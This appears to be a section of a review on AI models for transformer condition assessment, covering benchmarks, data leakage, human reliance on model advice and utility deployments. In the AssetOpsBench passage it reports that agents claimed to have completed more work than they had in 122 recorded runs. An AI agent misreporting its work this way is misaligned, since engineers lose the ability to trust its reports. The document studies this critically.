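The standard gas methods can give conflicting answers for the same sample, but that doesn't mean a model should replace them. *Artificial intelligence and classical methods in DGA interpretation*, a paper for CIGRE's 2026 session, reports that models detected abnormal gas patterns earlier than methods based on fixed limits, because they responded to small changes in several gases at once. It describes the two approaches as complementary. However, an early alarm is only useful if the model doesn't also raise alarms on the many transformers that stay healthy, and a case study can't show how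 often it would.

Health scores are harder to test than fault labels. Rajora and colleagues properly tested how well their program fills in missing measurements, by hiding known measurements and comparing them with the program's estimates. But they judged the health score by whether it sorted the transformers into well-separated groups, and a score can do that while still putting the wrong transformers in the worst group.

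### EPRI's comparisons

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation that utilities fund, has much more data than most researchers. According to the trade magazine T&D World, it has collected and classified more than 640,000 gas records from 46,600 transformers at 27 utilities. EPRI planned to give AI suppliers part of the data for training and hold back another part. It would then compare the suppliers' programs with the standard gas methods and with its own Power Transformer Expert System (PTX), which applies rules based on experts' knowledge.

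This is a good design because the suppliers neither choose the test cases nor mark the answers. EPRI isn't entirely neutral, since PTX is its own product, but it has less reason than a supplier to exaggerate what AI can do. The article describes the plan but gives no scores.

EPRI has since trained AI models and tested them against PTX. On a large US utility's fleet, a hybrid of the two predicted failures better than either alone and raised fewer false alarms. EPRI's summary doesn't quantify the improvement, but an improvement is believable because PTX's rules and the models' learned patterns probably lead to different mistakes.

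EPRI's *Research Status & Deliverables* describes two checks of PTX: blind tests on transformers that failed and transformers still in service, and a comparison of the program's paper-ageing index with laboratory measurements of the paper. The laboratory comparison is especially useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. EPRI's *Project Overview* leaves open whether deep learning (neural networks with many layers) improves on present ways of interpreting gas measurements.

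PTX contains only what specialists could write down as rules, so outperforming it does not show that a model would outperform a specialist. The asset manager would learn more from a blind test in which commercial programs and practising specialists assess the same files, but published tests of this kind are hard to find.

### How far experts agree

It is also hard to find direct measurements of how often specialists agree about the same oil sample. Any such figure needs a correction for chance. Suppose two engineers each call 5% of transformers faulty. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because both said "healthy". Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

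κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two engineers who agree on 92% of the transformers have a kappa of only 0.16.

Some evidence comes from *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of maintenance tasks for AI agents that covers other industrial equipment. Four experts judged the agents' work on 40 tasks. Kappa was 0.79 on whether the agent had retrieved the right data and 0.62 on whether it had completed the task. Experts also rated how realistic 25 of the tasks were. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single expert's rating was only 0.23, but that of the panel's average was 0.88. Specialists may well agree more about gas samples, because realism is a vaguer question than whether a transformer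 is arcing. Even so, a supplier probably gets better labels from a panel's judgements than from a single engineer's.

### When the label is an opinion

Most transformers never fail, and engineers rarely open a healthy one to check its condition. Many of the labels used to test models are therefore engineers' opinions or the outputs of standard rules, and tests against these labels measure how well a model reproduces those opinions or rules.

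Suppose the possible answers are "faulty" and "healthy", the labels are right for 85% of transformers, and a model matches the labels 95% of the time. The model could be right anywhere from 80% of the time, if the label is right whenever they disagree, to 90%, if the label is wrong whenever they disagree. The test can't show where in this range the model falls. A perfect model would match the labels only 85% of the time, so it would score ten points lower on the test than this model.

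The standard rules are sometimes wrong. *Comparison of Dissolved Gas Analysis Interpretation* concludes that a transformer classed as abnormal by the international gas standards is in normal condition if the gases stay at normal levels after engineers purify the oil and take new samples. It also warns that electrical tests can miss an early fault, so a clean electrical result doesn't prove the gas alarm was false.

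The best labels come from inspecting the inside of a transformer. Many researchers use a public collection called IEC TC 10, which pairs gas samples with what engineers found in these inspections. But engineers usually open a transformer because it has failed or because they suspect a serious fault. A model can do well on such cases and still be poor at telling an early fault from normal ageing, which is what a utility most needs when it has years to plan a replacement.

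### Equipment the model has already seen

EPRI's collection has about 14 gas records per transformer. Suppose a researcher put a random 80% of such records in the training set and the rest in the test set. For a test record from a transformer with 14 records, the chance that none of the other 13 were in the training set would be less than one in a billion. Gas levels often change slowly, so the model could match the test record to a training record from the same transformer and repeat its label. Putting all of a transformer's records in the same set avoids this problem, which is called leakage.

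Research on other machines suggests how much accuracy a model can lose on equipment it was not trained on. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, tested models on 24 public data sets covering bearings, engines, wind turbines and other equipment, but no transformers. Wherever the data allowed, they tested each model only on machines that were not in its training data. For one set of bearings, published methods had reported accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9%. When an AI agent rebuilt three of these methods from the papers and tested them on bearings they were not trained on, their accuracy was 58% to 67%. All three misclassified damage to the bearing's inner ring as damage to the outer ring. Chen and colleagues could not obtain the original divisions of the data, so they are not certain what caused the gap. In another widely used bearing collection, researchers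 had already found pieces of the same recording in both the training and test sets.

Keeping machines separate doesn't remove every false clue. In one data set, experimenters had introduced faults into several air-handling units on the same schedule. Most of the strongest agents built models that used the date and time to predict the fault. These models scored up to 86, on a scale where 0 means no better than a simple baseline and 100 means no errors. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, the scores fell to about 18 or less.

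Transformer data could easily contain a similar clue, because utilities take oil samples more often from transformers that worry them. A model given the sampling dates could score well by detecting that an engineer was already worried, but it would then be useless for finding transformers whose problems nobody had noticed.

Scoring conventions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Studies that predict the remaining life of simulated jet engines usually treat any life longer than 125 cycles as exactly 125. Under that convention, three of the four methods that Chen and colleagues rebuilt were wrong by 13.7 to 18.7 cycles on average. When tested against the true remaining life of the same engines, all four were wrong by 31 to 37 cycles. A supplier could make its model look better in the same way by counting every transformer with more than ten years left as having exactly ten.

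### Failures that nobody allowed to happen

When a company replaces a suspect transformer, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Anyone testing a model on the company's past cases has to decide how to count that transformer, and the choice can change the test result a great deal.

Suppose 30 transformers failed in service over several years, and engineers replaced another 60 as a precaution. Of those 60, 20 would have failed within a year, though nobody knows which. A new model, run on the old data, flags 15 of the 30 failures, 50 of the 60 replaced transformers (including 19 of the 20 that would have failed) and 200 healthy transformers.

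| How the test counts replaced transformers | Share of failures caught | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 50% | 7% |
| As healthy | 50% | 6% |
| As failures | 72% | 25% |
| Correctly, if anyone knew | 68% | 13% |

Leaving out the transformers that engineers replaced removes the cases they found easiest to spot, so the model gets no credit for spotting them too. Counting the replaced transformers as failures rewards the model for agreeing with the engineers, even about the 40 that they replaced unnecessarily. This second method doubles the apparent share of true alarms, which gives a supplier an obvious reason to prefer it.

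Dismantling replaced transformers gives a company some of the best evidence it can get about how accurate its model and its engineers are. If engineers find burnt paper beside a winding, the alarm was probably justified, although they still can't tell whether the transformer would have lasted another year.

### Language-model agents on maintenance tasks

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, searching databases and running other software. A utility might use one to read a transformer's history, run a gas diagnosis and draft a work order.

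The original AssetOpsBench has 141 tasks, which reliability engineers helped to write over 18 months. The tasks are based on four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use. The chiller had been switched off all week, so the right answer is that there isn't enough data. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when it chose each step after getting the result of the previous one, but only 38% when it planned every step in advance. Two smaller models handled sensor questions fairly well but completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks.

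GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the types of error are still worth knowing. In about 881 recorded runs, Patel and colleagues found 122 cases in which an agent claimed to have completed more than it had. This matters because an engineer who reads "maintenance history checked, no concerns" needs to know that the check took place.

Later tests have higher scores, but their tasks and marking schemes differ, so the scores don't form a trend. *PHMForge* (Li, 2026) used 99 expert-written tasks on rotating machines, aircraft engines and batteries. The best combination of model and software passed 80.8% of them, and most of the remaining errors came from using tools in the wrong order or coordinating them badly. In *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the best model scored 74.2% on power-system tasks that required finding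 evidence and reasoning from it.

The data can matter as much as the model. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) moved AssetOpsBench's records into a database that stores the links between equipment, sensors and faults. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to 82–83% when it wrote database queries instead of reading documents. Their company makes the database, so they have an interest in this result. It still makes sense, because many of the original errors were miscounted events and invented equipment numbers.

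Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also scored 99% without a language model, by writing rules for the types of question in the test. For 53 of the 139 questions they used, the rules supplied an answer without looking anything up in the database. The researchers acknowledge that someone would have to rewrite the rules for a new test. A buyer who saw only the 99% might think the rule-based system was the best.

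A public contest on AssetOpsBench tested whether scores carry over to new tasks. Each team's program faced 11 public tasks and then 11 hidden ones about types of equipment it had not seen. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports no correlation between public and hidden scores in the part of the contest that tested how well programs carried out a plan (−0.13, across 13 teams). The public leader fell from 8 tasks out of 11 to 5, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. With so few tasks and teams, luck could account for much of this, and a modest real correlation could have gone unnoticed. But a utility that picked its supplier from the public ranking would also have been relying on only 11 tasks.

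The original AssetOpsBench tasks did not involve transformers. In *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2026) added transformer tasks, along with tools for gas diagnosis, winding temperature, load and a health index. They evaluated how quickly and how well a language model could write new test tasks. The health index tool is itself a model trained on labelled scores, so an agent that passes on a wrong score could still get full marks for using the right tool. EPRI is testing language models on questions from 94 specialists and repeating the tests to see how stable the answers are. Those questions test knowledge of the industry, which is only part of what an engineer needs to judge a particular transformer.

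Agents can also build the condition models. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents had two hours to write a program that would work on machines they had not seen. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reduced error by an average of 43% relative to a simple baseline, and its own designs did at least as well as 24 of 30 versions of published methods. But nearly one in ten of its programs did worse than the baseline. If a utility can get a custom model in an afternoon, the hard part is checking whether it is one of the bad ones, which requires well-labelled records of real failures.

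### What a supplier's accuracy claim is worth

A high accuracy figure shows that a program can reproduce the labels in data similar to its test data. To infer anything about its own transformers, a utility needs the numbers behind the percentage, starting with how many real failures the test included. Suppose a supplier says that its model catches 80% of failures:

| Failures in the test | Failures caught | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
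|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

At the failure rate in CIGRE's newer survey, a fleet of 1,000 transformers would take about 18 years to accumulate 50 failures. Few utilities can test a model on that many failures using only their own transformers, and a supplier that claims to have tested one on that many should be able to say whose transformers it used.

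The supplier should also explain who or what produced the labels, whether any test transformer appeared in the training data, and how the test counted transformers that the owner replaced early. It should give the number of false alarms and the results for each type of fault. A comparison with a simple rule, such as the standard gas limits, is essential because a model that catches 80% of failures adds little if the gas limits catch 78% with the same number of false alarms. If the supplier can't provide this information, the accuracy figure is not a reason to change any maintenance decision.

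A larger utility can run its own test. It gives the supplier only the records that existed at a past date and asks for a ranking of its transformers. The utility's engineers, each working alone, rank the same transformers from the same records. Someone who took no part then compares both sets of rankings with what happened afterwards. Engineers from another region are a better choice, because local ones may remember some of the failures. The test shows the utility how accurate the model is on its own equipment, how accurate its engineers are, and how often they agree.

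Such a test will still include few failures. It can reveal that a model ranks failed transformers no higher in risk than healthy ones, but it probably can't show which of two good models is better. A company with a few dozen transformers has too few failures for even this check and has to rely on tests from other fleets. Those tests deserve more weight if the fleets are similar to its own in design, age and load. The company also has good reason to contribute its own failure records to a shared collection such as EPRI's.

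## Experiments on people who receive a model's advice

Testing a model on past cases measures only the model. At a utility, an engineer or manager usually reads the model's output before deciding, so the outcome also depends on how that person uses the advice. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance. Experimenters measure both by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording when they follow it.

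No controlled experiment appears to have tested utility asset managers who decide whether to repair or replace power equipment. The nearest evidence comes from factory inspectors, truck technicians, engineering students and nuclear plant staff. *Design Knowledge for Deep-Learning-Enabled Image-Based Decision Support Systems* concerns power lines, but it sets out design principles for the software, such as giving maintenance engineers fault diagnoses they can interpret.

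### Inspectors, technicians and nuclear plant staff

The strongest of these experiments took place at a Siemens electronics factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, recruited all 48 workers available on one shift. Each had 35 minutes to check 200 product images for defects such as missing components. Every worker saw a quality score from a model, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where in the image the model located a possible defect.

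Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 96.3% for those who also saw the heatmap. The model alone would have reached 95.6%. The first group would therefore have done better by accepting every answer, mainly because they overruled 6.5% of the model's correct judgements. Both groups took about five seconds per image. No group worked without the model, so the experiment can't show how much the score helped.

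Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, used a task closer to condition assessment. They asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was normal, slightly faulty or failed. The advice was wrong in 8 of 48 cases. Depending on the round, students also saw how much weight each sensor reading carried, the rules behind the diagnosis, both, or neither. None of these displays significantly changed how often students judged the component correctly, followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. However, the 24 students together received wrong advice only 48 times with each display, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on how often they rejected it.

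The best evidence on working technicians comes from field data. In *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, Harris and Yellen (2024) studied several hundred technicians who maintain a large American company's trucks. In 2020 the company bought software that warns of likely engine breakdowns. An alert raised the chance of a repair that week by 18 percentage points, from a usual rate of about 10.5%, so technicians responded to the alerts but did not always follow them. Overall, though, the rates of repairs and breakdowns did not change significantly after the software arrived.

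Harris and Yellen suspected that rising repair costs had hidden the benefit, so they built a statistical model of the technicians' decisions to separate the two effects. They measured how well technicians judged risk as the chance that a truck about to break down would get a higher risk estimate than one that wasn't. Guessing would give 50%, and the technicians improved from about 60% to 70%. Harris and Yellen estimated the saving at $240 to $480 per truck per year. These figures depend on the statistical model being right, especially because the comparison spans the start of the pandemic.

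Nearly all of the saving came from repairs that technicians no longer carried out, because they could treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. Relying on the absence of an alert is reasonable for trucks, where a missed fault usually leads to a tow and a late delivery, but a missed fault in a transformer can cause a fire.

Nuclear plant staff have been more sceptical. In 2022 Idaho National Laboratory showed two people six screens from a model that looks for blockages in a plant's cooling-water system. Three of the screens diagnosed a blockage, with low, medium and high confidence. For these three screens, the participants recommended maintenance in only one of their six decisions and preferred to wait for more information in the other five. They doubted the model partly because it relied on three temperatures that they considered useless for diagnosis, and they said they would trust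 it more if it reasoned as they do.

This caution may have been reasonable, because collecting more evidence is often the right response to an alarm. The wish for a model whose reasoning resembles its user's is harder to defend, because such a model would probably make the same errors as the user.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 32 people at a nuclear industry conference about a later version of the software. Twenty-seven agreed that the screen gave them enough information to trust the software's recommendation. But only 7 said they would trust the model over their own conclusion if the two conflicted, while 9 would not and 16 were neutral. A utility that asks its engineers whether they trust a new program may therefore learn little about what they will do when they disagree with it.

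Simulator studies have been more encouraging. In 1991, operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway made better diagnoses with a program built from expert rules, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), a support system improved the performance and reduced the mental burden of 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new operators. Its developers recommended it for training. Neither result shows how experienced staff respond when a machine-learning model is wrong.

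### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a model's advice even when the advice is more accurate than the alternative. The name comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who asked people to choose between a model's forecasts and a person's, with money at stake. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

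Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave it less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Engineers' expertise may likewise lead them to discount good advice.

People can also believe they are improving on a model's answers when they are making them worse. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants received advice from a system that was right 80% of the time, but their final answers were right only 64% of the time. They guessed that the system had been right about 58% of the time and that they had been right about 65% of the time with its help.

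### Automation bias

Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Much of the early research used flight simulators. People with an automated aid missed problems that the aid failed to report, and followed its instructions even when their instruments showed that it was wrong.

*Check the box!* summarises research on preventing this bias. Making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced it, as did warning them about it and encouraging them to check the aid. Crews were as prone to the bias as individuals, so a utility should not assume that a committee will catch a model's error that one engineer has missed.

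Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%.

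Training people to use AI does not fully protect them from its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports another study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions. The study's researchers argue that organisations should test the software and its users together, including on cases where the software performs badly.

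### Whether the combination beats the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, as asset managers do.

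People and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. To apply this finding, a utility needs to know whether its model or its engineers are more accurate, and few utilities have enough equipment failures to find out. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so adding a person probably makes the result worse more often now, at least where the model has enough data.

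Average accuracy can be misleading when some errors are worse than others. In their second experiment, Senoner and colleagues asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw only the model's score had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 82.2% for the model alone, so by that measure they would have done better to accept all of its answers. But they found 90% of the lesions, while the model alone found 71%. They also raised more false alarms, though for the invented company, missing fewer problems would be worth the extra false alarms.

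The newest studies mostly examine what happens when a model's advice is wrong and how to change the way people receive advice. They have not overturned the meta-analysis's findings.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An explanation is useful if it helps people tell good advice from bad. If it only makes the model more persuasive, people will follow more of its correct advice and more of its mistakes. The experiments by Senoner and colleagues and by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues measured both effects:

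| People | Explanation | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspectors | Heatmap | Rose from 93.5% to 98.6% | Rose from 86.4% to 96.9% |
| Radiologists | Heatmap | Rose from 72.4% to 82.1% | Fell from 57.7% to 50.8% |
| Engineering students | Sensor weights, rules or both | No significant change | No significant change |

Inspectors with heatmaps followed more of the correct advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the correct advice, but they accepted more of the wrong advice, although this second difference is small enough to be due to chance. They still had a higher balanced accuracy than radiologists without heatmaps, because the model was usually right.

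One likely reason for the difference is how easily people could check the explanation. If a heatmap marks a missing component, an inspector can compare that spot with a picture of a sound product, but a radiologist who looks at the marked part of a lung still has to make a difficult judgement. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this account. In its experiments, people solved mazes with a simulated AI and accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves.

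Transformers offer examples of both kinds. A mark around a hot joint in an infrared image is easy to check. A chart showing that acetylene contributed most to a diagnosis of arcing explains what influenced the model, but the engineer still has to work out whether the transformer is arcing. The students' results are discouraging for such charts. Half of the wrong advice they received was based on the wrong sensor readings, and the other half weighted readings wrongly. The charts showed both the readings and the weights, yet students did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. However, they had learned to calculate the answer by hand, so they may not have needed the charts.

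An explanation can also distract people from the evidence. Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025), in *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, tracked the eyes of ten people during a maintenance task from textile fibre production. Those who saw a map of the data that had influenced the model trusted it more, were less suspicious of it, and spent less time looking at the data. Their decisions were also slightly closer to an expert's. Ten participants are too few to justify much more than a larger experiment. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, reports steadier trust when warnings on a factory press line came with causes and suggested actions, but tested only three operators.

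Displaying a model's confidence seems to affect people's trust more than the accuracy of their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people followed a model more when it displayed high confidence than when it displayed low confidence, as they should. Their decisions were no more accurate, probably because they knew little that the model didn't. An engineer with a recent bushing test that the model lacks might do better. The format also matters, because people often misread probabilities. Idaho National Laboratory's screen therefore gave confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" and revealed the percentage only when the user pointed at the word. But an asset manager needs the percentage to apply the cost-ratio rule.

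Showing similar past cases may be a better way to explain a model's advice than highlighting the data that influenced it. Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared the two using tasks such as guessing a person's occupation from a biography. Highlighting made people accept more wrong advice, while past cases were less harmful. A gas model could show the three most similar transformers and what engineers found inside each one. If the three had different faults, the engineer would have an obvious reason to doubt the diagnosis. Nobody appears to have tested this with transformer engineers, and there may be fewer than three past cases of a rare fault.

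People who have little trust in a model tend to reject its correct advice, and people who trust it a lot tend to accept its wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a system that gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Among lay people and doctors, this cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A program that recommends replacing a transformer could easily give reasons against its answer too, by listing the evidence that the transformer is sound.

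### Judging before or after seeing the output

An engineer who sees the model's diagnosis of "arcing" before reading the gas history may look only for signs of arcing. Asking for the engineer's judgement first avoids this. It also gives the manager an opinion that the model has not influenced, which is needed for the calculation that combines the engineer's and the model's judgements as separate evidence.

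Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared showing an AI's findings to veterinary radiologists before and after they recorded a provisional answer. Among the 19 participants, those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants' least favorite designs were the ones that reduced overreliance the most.

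Judging before seeing the model's advice therefore makes people more independent of the model, but not necessarily more accurate. If the model is much better than the engineer, greater independence will reduce accuracy. Like the engineer's review itself, judging first is most worthwhile before an expensive replacement. It is hardly worthwhile when screening hundreds of transformers to decide which ones need another oil sample.

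*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment proposed by nuclear researchers, in which users enter their own diagnosis and then see the model's. The researchers expect trust to grow as more of the diagnoses match. The experiment would measure trust, but matching diagnoses are weak evidence that the model deserves it, because the same bad data can mislead both the user and the model. Trust should instead depend on what engineers find when they open the equipment.

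### From experiments to asset managers

These results apply only partly to utilities because the experiments differ from utility decisions in several ways. The factory workers spent five seconds on each image and the radiologists about eleven, while an asset manager may spend weeks on one transformer. More time allows more checking, which should reduce automation bias. It also lets more people influence the decision, but the flight-simulator results suggest that this doesn't necessarily help.

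The pattern of errors is different too. Advice in the students' experiment was right five times out of six, whereas 50 of the invented company's 54 alarms were false, and a missed failure might go unnoticed for years. That company's asset manager could easily come to trust alarms too little and their absence too much. No experiment has tested this dangerous combination.

Working engineers also have more at stake than participants in an experiment. The flight-simulator studies suggest that responsibility makes people check more carefully. It might also make an engineer follow the model because agreement is easier to defend afterwards, or order every test available to avoid blame. Experiments with students paid by the hour can't show which of these effects is strongest.

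Regulators face the same shortage of direct evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2022) acknowledges that much of its human-factors guidance rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, note that there has been little discussion of how to present AI diagnoses to operators. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, were extending their experiments to compare university students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory, which may soon narrow one gap in the evidence.

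A utility could run its own experiment as part of a test on its past cases. It would show engineers the model's output for a random half of the files and include some outputs it knows to be wrong. Twelve engineers judging 20 files each would make 240 decisions, enough to reveal a large effect, such as engineers accepting most of the wrong outputs.

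## What utilities report from models in use

Only utilities that use a model can report whether it changes what they repair and whether fewer machines fail as a result, because tests on past cases and experiments on people can't show either. The most detailed accounts come from three American utilities: Duke Energy, Con Edison, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Comparable accounts from other countries are hard to find.

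### Duke Energy's hybrid system

Duke Energy has more than 10,000 large transformers and about 25,000 substation circuit breakers. When its finance staff asked which transformers to replace, experts in each region used to answer from their own spreadsheets, and some had more than 1,000 transformers to assess. Then a transformer that was on nobody's list would fail. This account comes from *Duke Energy's Hybrid Approach to AI*, a T&D World article by Tom Rhodes of Duke and Tony McGrail of Doble.

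Duke's first attempts at machine learning failed. Rhodes, Mitiche and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Machine Learning Applications*, blame the data first. Duke had kept poor records of failed equipment, its databases did not match each other, and nobody had paid to clean them. Manufacturers build large transformers by hand, so even units of the same design differ. Duke had also left the work to data scientists and IT staff who did not know how transformers fail.

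Rhodes and McGrail add that machine learning assumes measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which gas levels do not. This is their weakest reason, because many methods, including those based on decision trees, don't assume this. However, bad records or missing failure data would make any method fail.

The system that Duke introduced in January 2019 starts with established engineering rules. It calculates Doble's condition scores, a gas score and the indices from EPRI's expert system, then puts them all on a common scale. A machine-learning program uses these results to help sort each transformer into one of six states. One is "normal". The other five have rules about who can set them:

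| State | Who or what can set it |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Software, when it finds a work order for more tests |
| Service | Software, when it finds a new work order for a repair |
| Risk identified | Software, from the engineering scores and machine learning |
| Stable | An expert only |
| Replace | An expert only |

The software can therefore flag a transformer, but only an expert can condemn it or declare it stable, and the expert must record comments. This requires an expert's check before an expensive replacement, when it is most useful, and prevents the software from clearing a suspect transformer by itself.

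The rules offer less protection against a fault that the software never flags. Duke's experts now finish their annual review of 10,000 transformers in a few days instead of several weeks, so they can't be reading every file closely. T&D World reports, without giving a count, that fewer bad transformers now go undetected, though the number is "not yet zero".

Rhodes and McGrail also say the hybrid is far more accurate than either rules or machine learning alone, though they again give no figures. McGrail's employer, Doble, sells some of the scores the system uses, so it benefits from this conclusion. But EPRI's comparison on a large American fleet also favoured a hybrid.

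Duke's team at first spent 80% of its time cleaning and checking records, and it expected to spend 60% maintaining them after the full launch. Other utilities that buy a model should probably budget for similar work, which the supplier's price may not include.

The team's biggest problem, however, was how managers read the scores. Managers asked why a transformer with a health score of 2.678 had failed before one with 2.714. Rhodes and colleagues point out that the scores are nowhere near accurate to three decimal places, and that 130 parts per million of a gas is not meaningfully different from 140. The team repeatedly had to refer managers back to the experts and explain that the tool showed experts where to look.

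The same presentation describes a way for a program to detect cases it should not assess. Researchers trained the program on partial-discharge patterns from generators. It compresses each new pattern and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the training data contained nothing similar. In a test, the program detected every unfamiliar pattern. A similar check could help a model that assesses power transformers flag new designs for an engineer to review, but the test covered only generators and other rotating machines.

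### Con Edison's feeders and manholes

Con Edison, which supplies New York City, began working with Columbia University in 2004 to find out whether its old records could predict failures. The work is old and dealt mainly with underground cables and manholes, but few utilities have published better tests since.

*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes a model that ranked Con Edison's feeders by their risk of failure. Feeders are the cables that carry power from substations to neighbourhoods, and Con Edison had more than 1,000 of them. When one fails, the others have to carry its load, which makes them more likely to fail too. After enough failures, the company has to shut down the whole local network. The model used about 300 facts about each feeder, such as the age and type of its cables, its past failures, recent electrical disturbances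 and its current load. Because the causes of failure changed with the seasons and with repairs, the system built a new model every four hours.

Operators in the control centres saw one program's estimate of which feeders were most likely to fail next and another's estimate of which failures would do the most harm. They then decided where to send crews and what to protect. Because the two estimates were separate, operators could see whether a feeder was near the top of the list because it was likely to fail or because its failure would do a lot of harm.

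The researchers checked the model by noting where each feeder ranked just before it failed, so the test was blind. By 2008, more than 60% of failures occurred in the 15% of feeders ranked most at risk, up from less than 30% in 2005. Fewer than 1% occurred in the quarter ranked least at risk. For an operator with few crews, this low-risk group may be as useful to identify as the high-risk one, because it shows which feeders can be left alone.

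Manholes were harder to predict. Damaged cable insulation can make a manhole smoke, catch fire or explode, but this happens to very few of them. The model learned from cable records, inspection reports and notes typed by dispatchers, who had spelled or abbreviated "service box" in at least 38 ways. For the blind test, the researchers ranked the 27,212 manholes in the Bronx using data from 2008 and earlier, then looked at what happened in 2009:

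| Position in the ranking | Manholes | Manholes with a serious event in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 2,721 | 8 |
| Next 10% | 2,721 | 2 |
| Other 80% | 21,770 | 8 |
| All | 27,212 | 18 |

The 2,721 manholes ranked in the worst 10% were more than four times as likely as the average manhole to have a serious event, but 2,713 of them had none. The safest 80% had as many events as the worst 10%. With only 18 events in total, the long-run share of events in the worst 10% could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%.

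A ranking like this is too weak to justify expensive work on every manhole near the top, but it can put inspections in a better order. Con Edison already gave each manhole a targeted inspection every five years, according to *Reactive point processes* (2015), so inspecting the riskiest ones first would cost little extra. *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (Rudin et al., 2010) reports that the company used the rankings to help prioritise repairs in Manhattan. *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011) reports that it was also able to use them for scheduling in Brooklyn and the Bronx.

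The best order for inspections also depends on practical matters that a failure model leaves out. *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* (2011) points out that the rankings did not account for repair costs or travel. A crew that followed the list strictly might have to cross the city to get from one manhole to the next.

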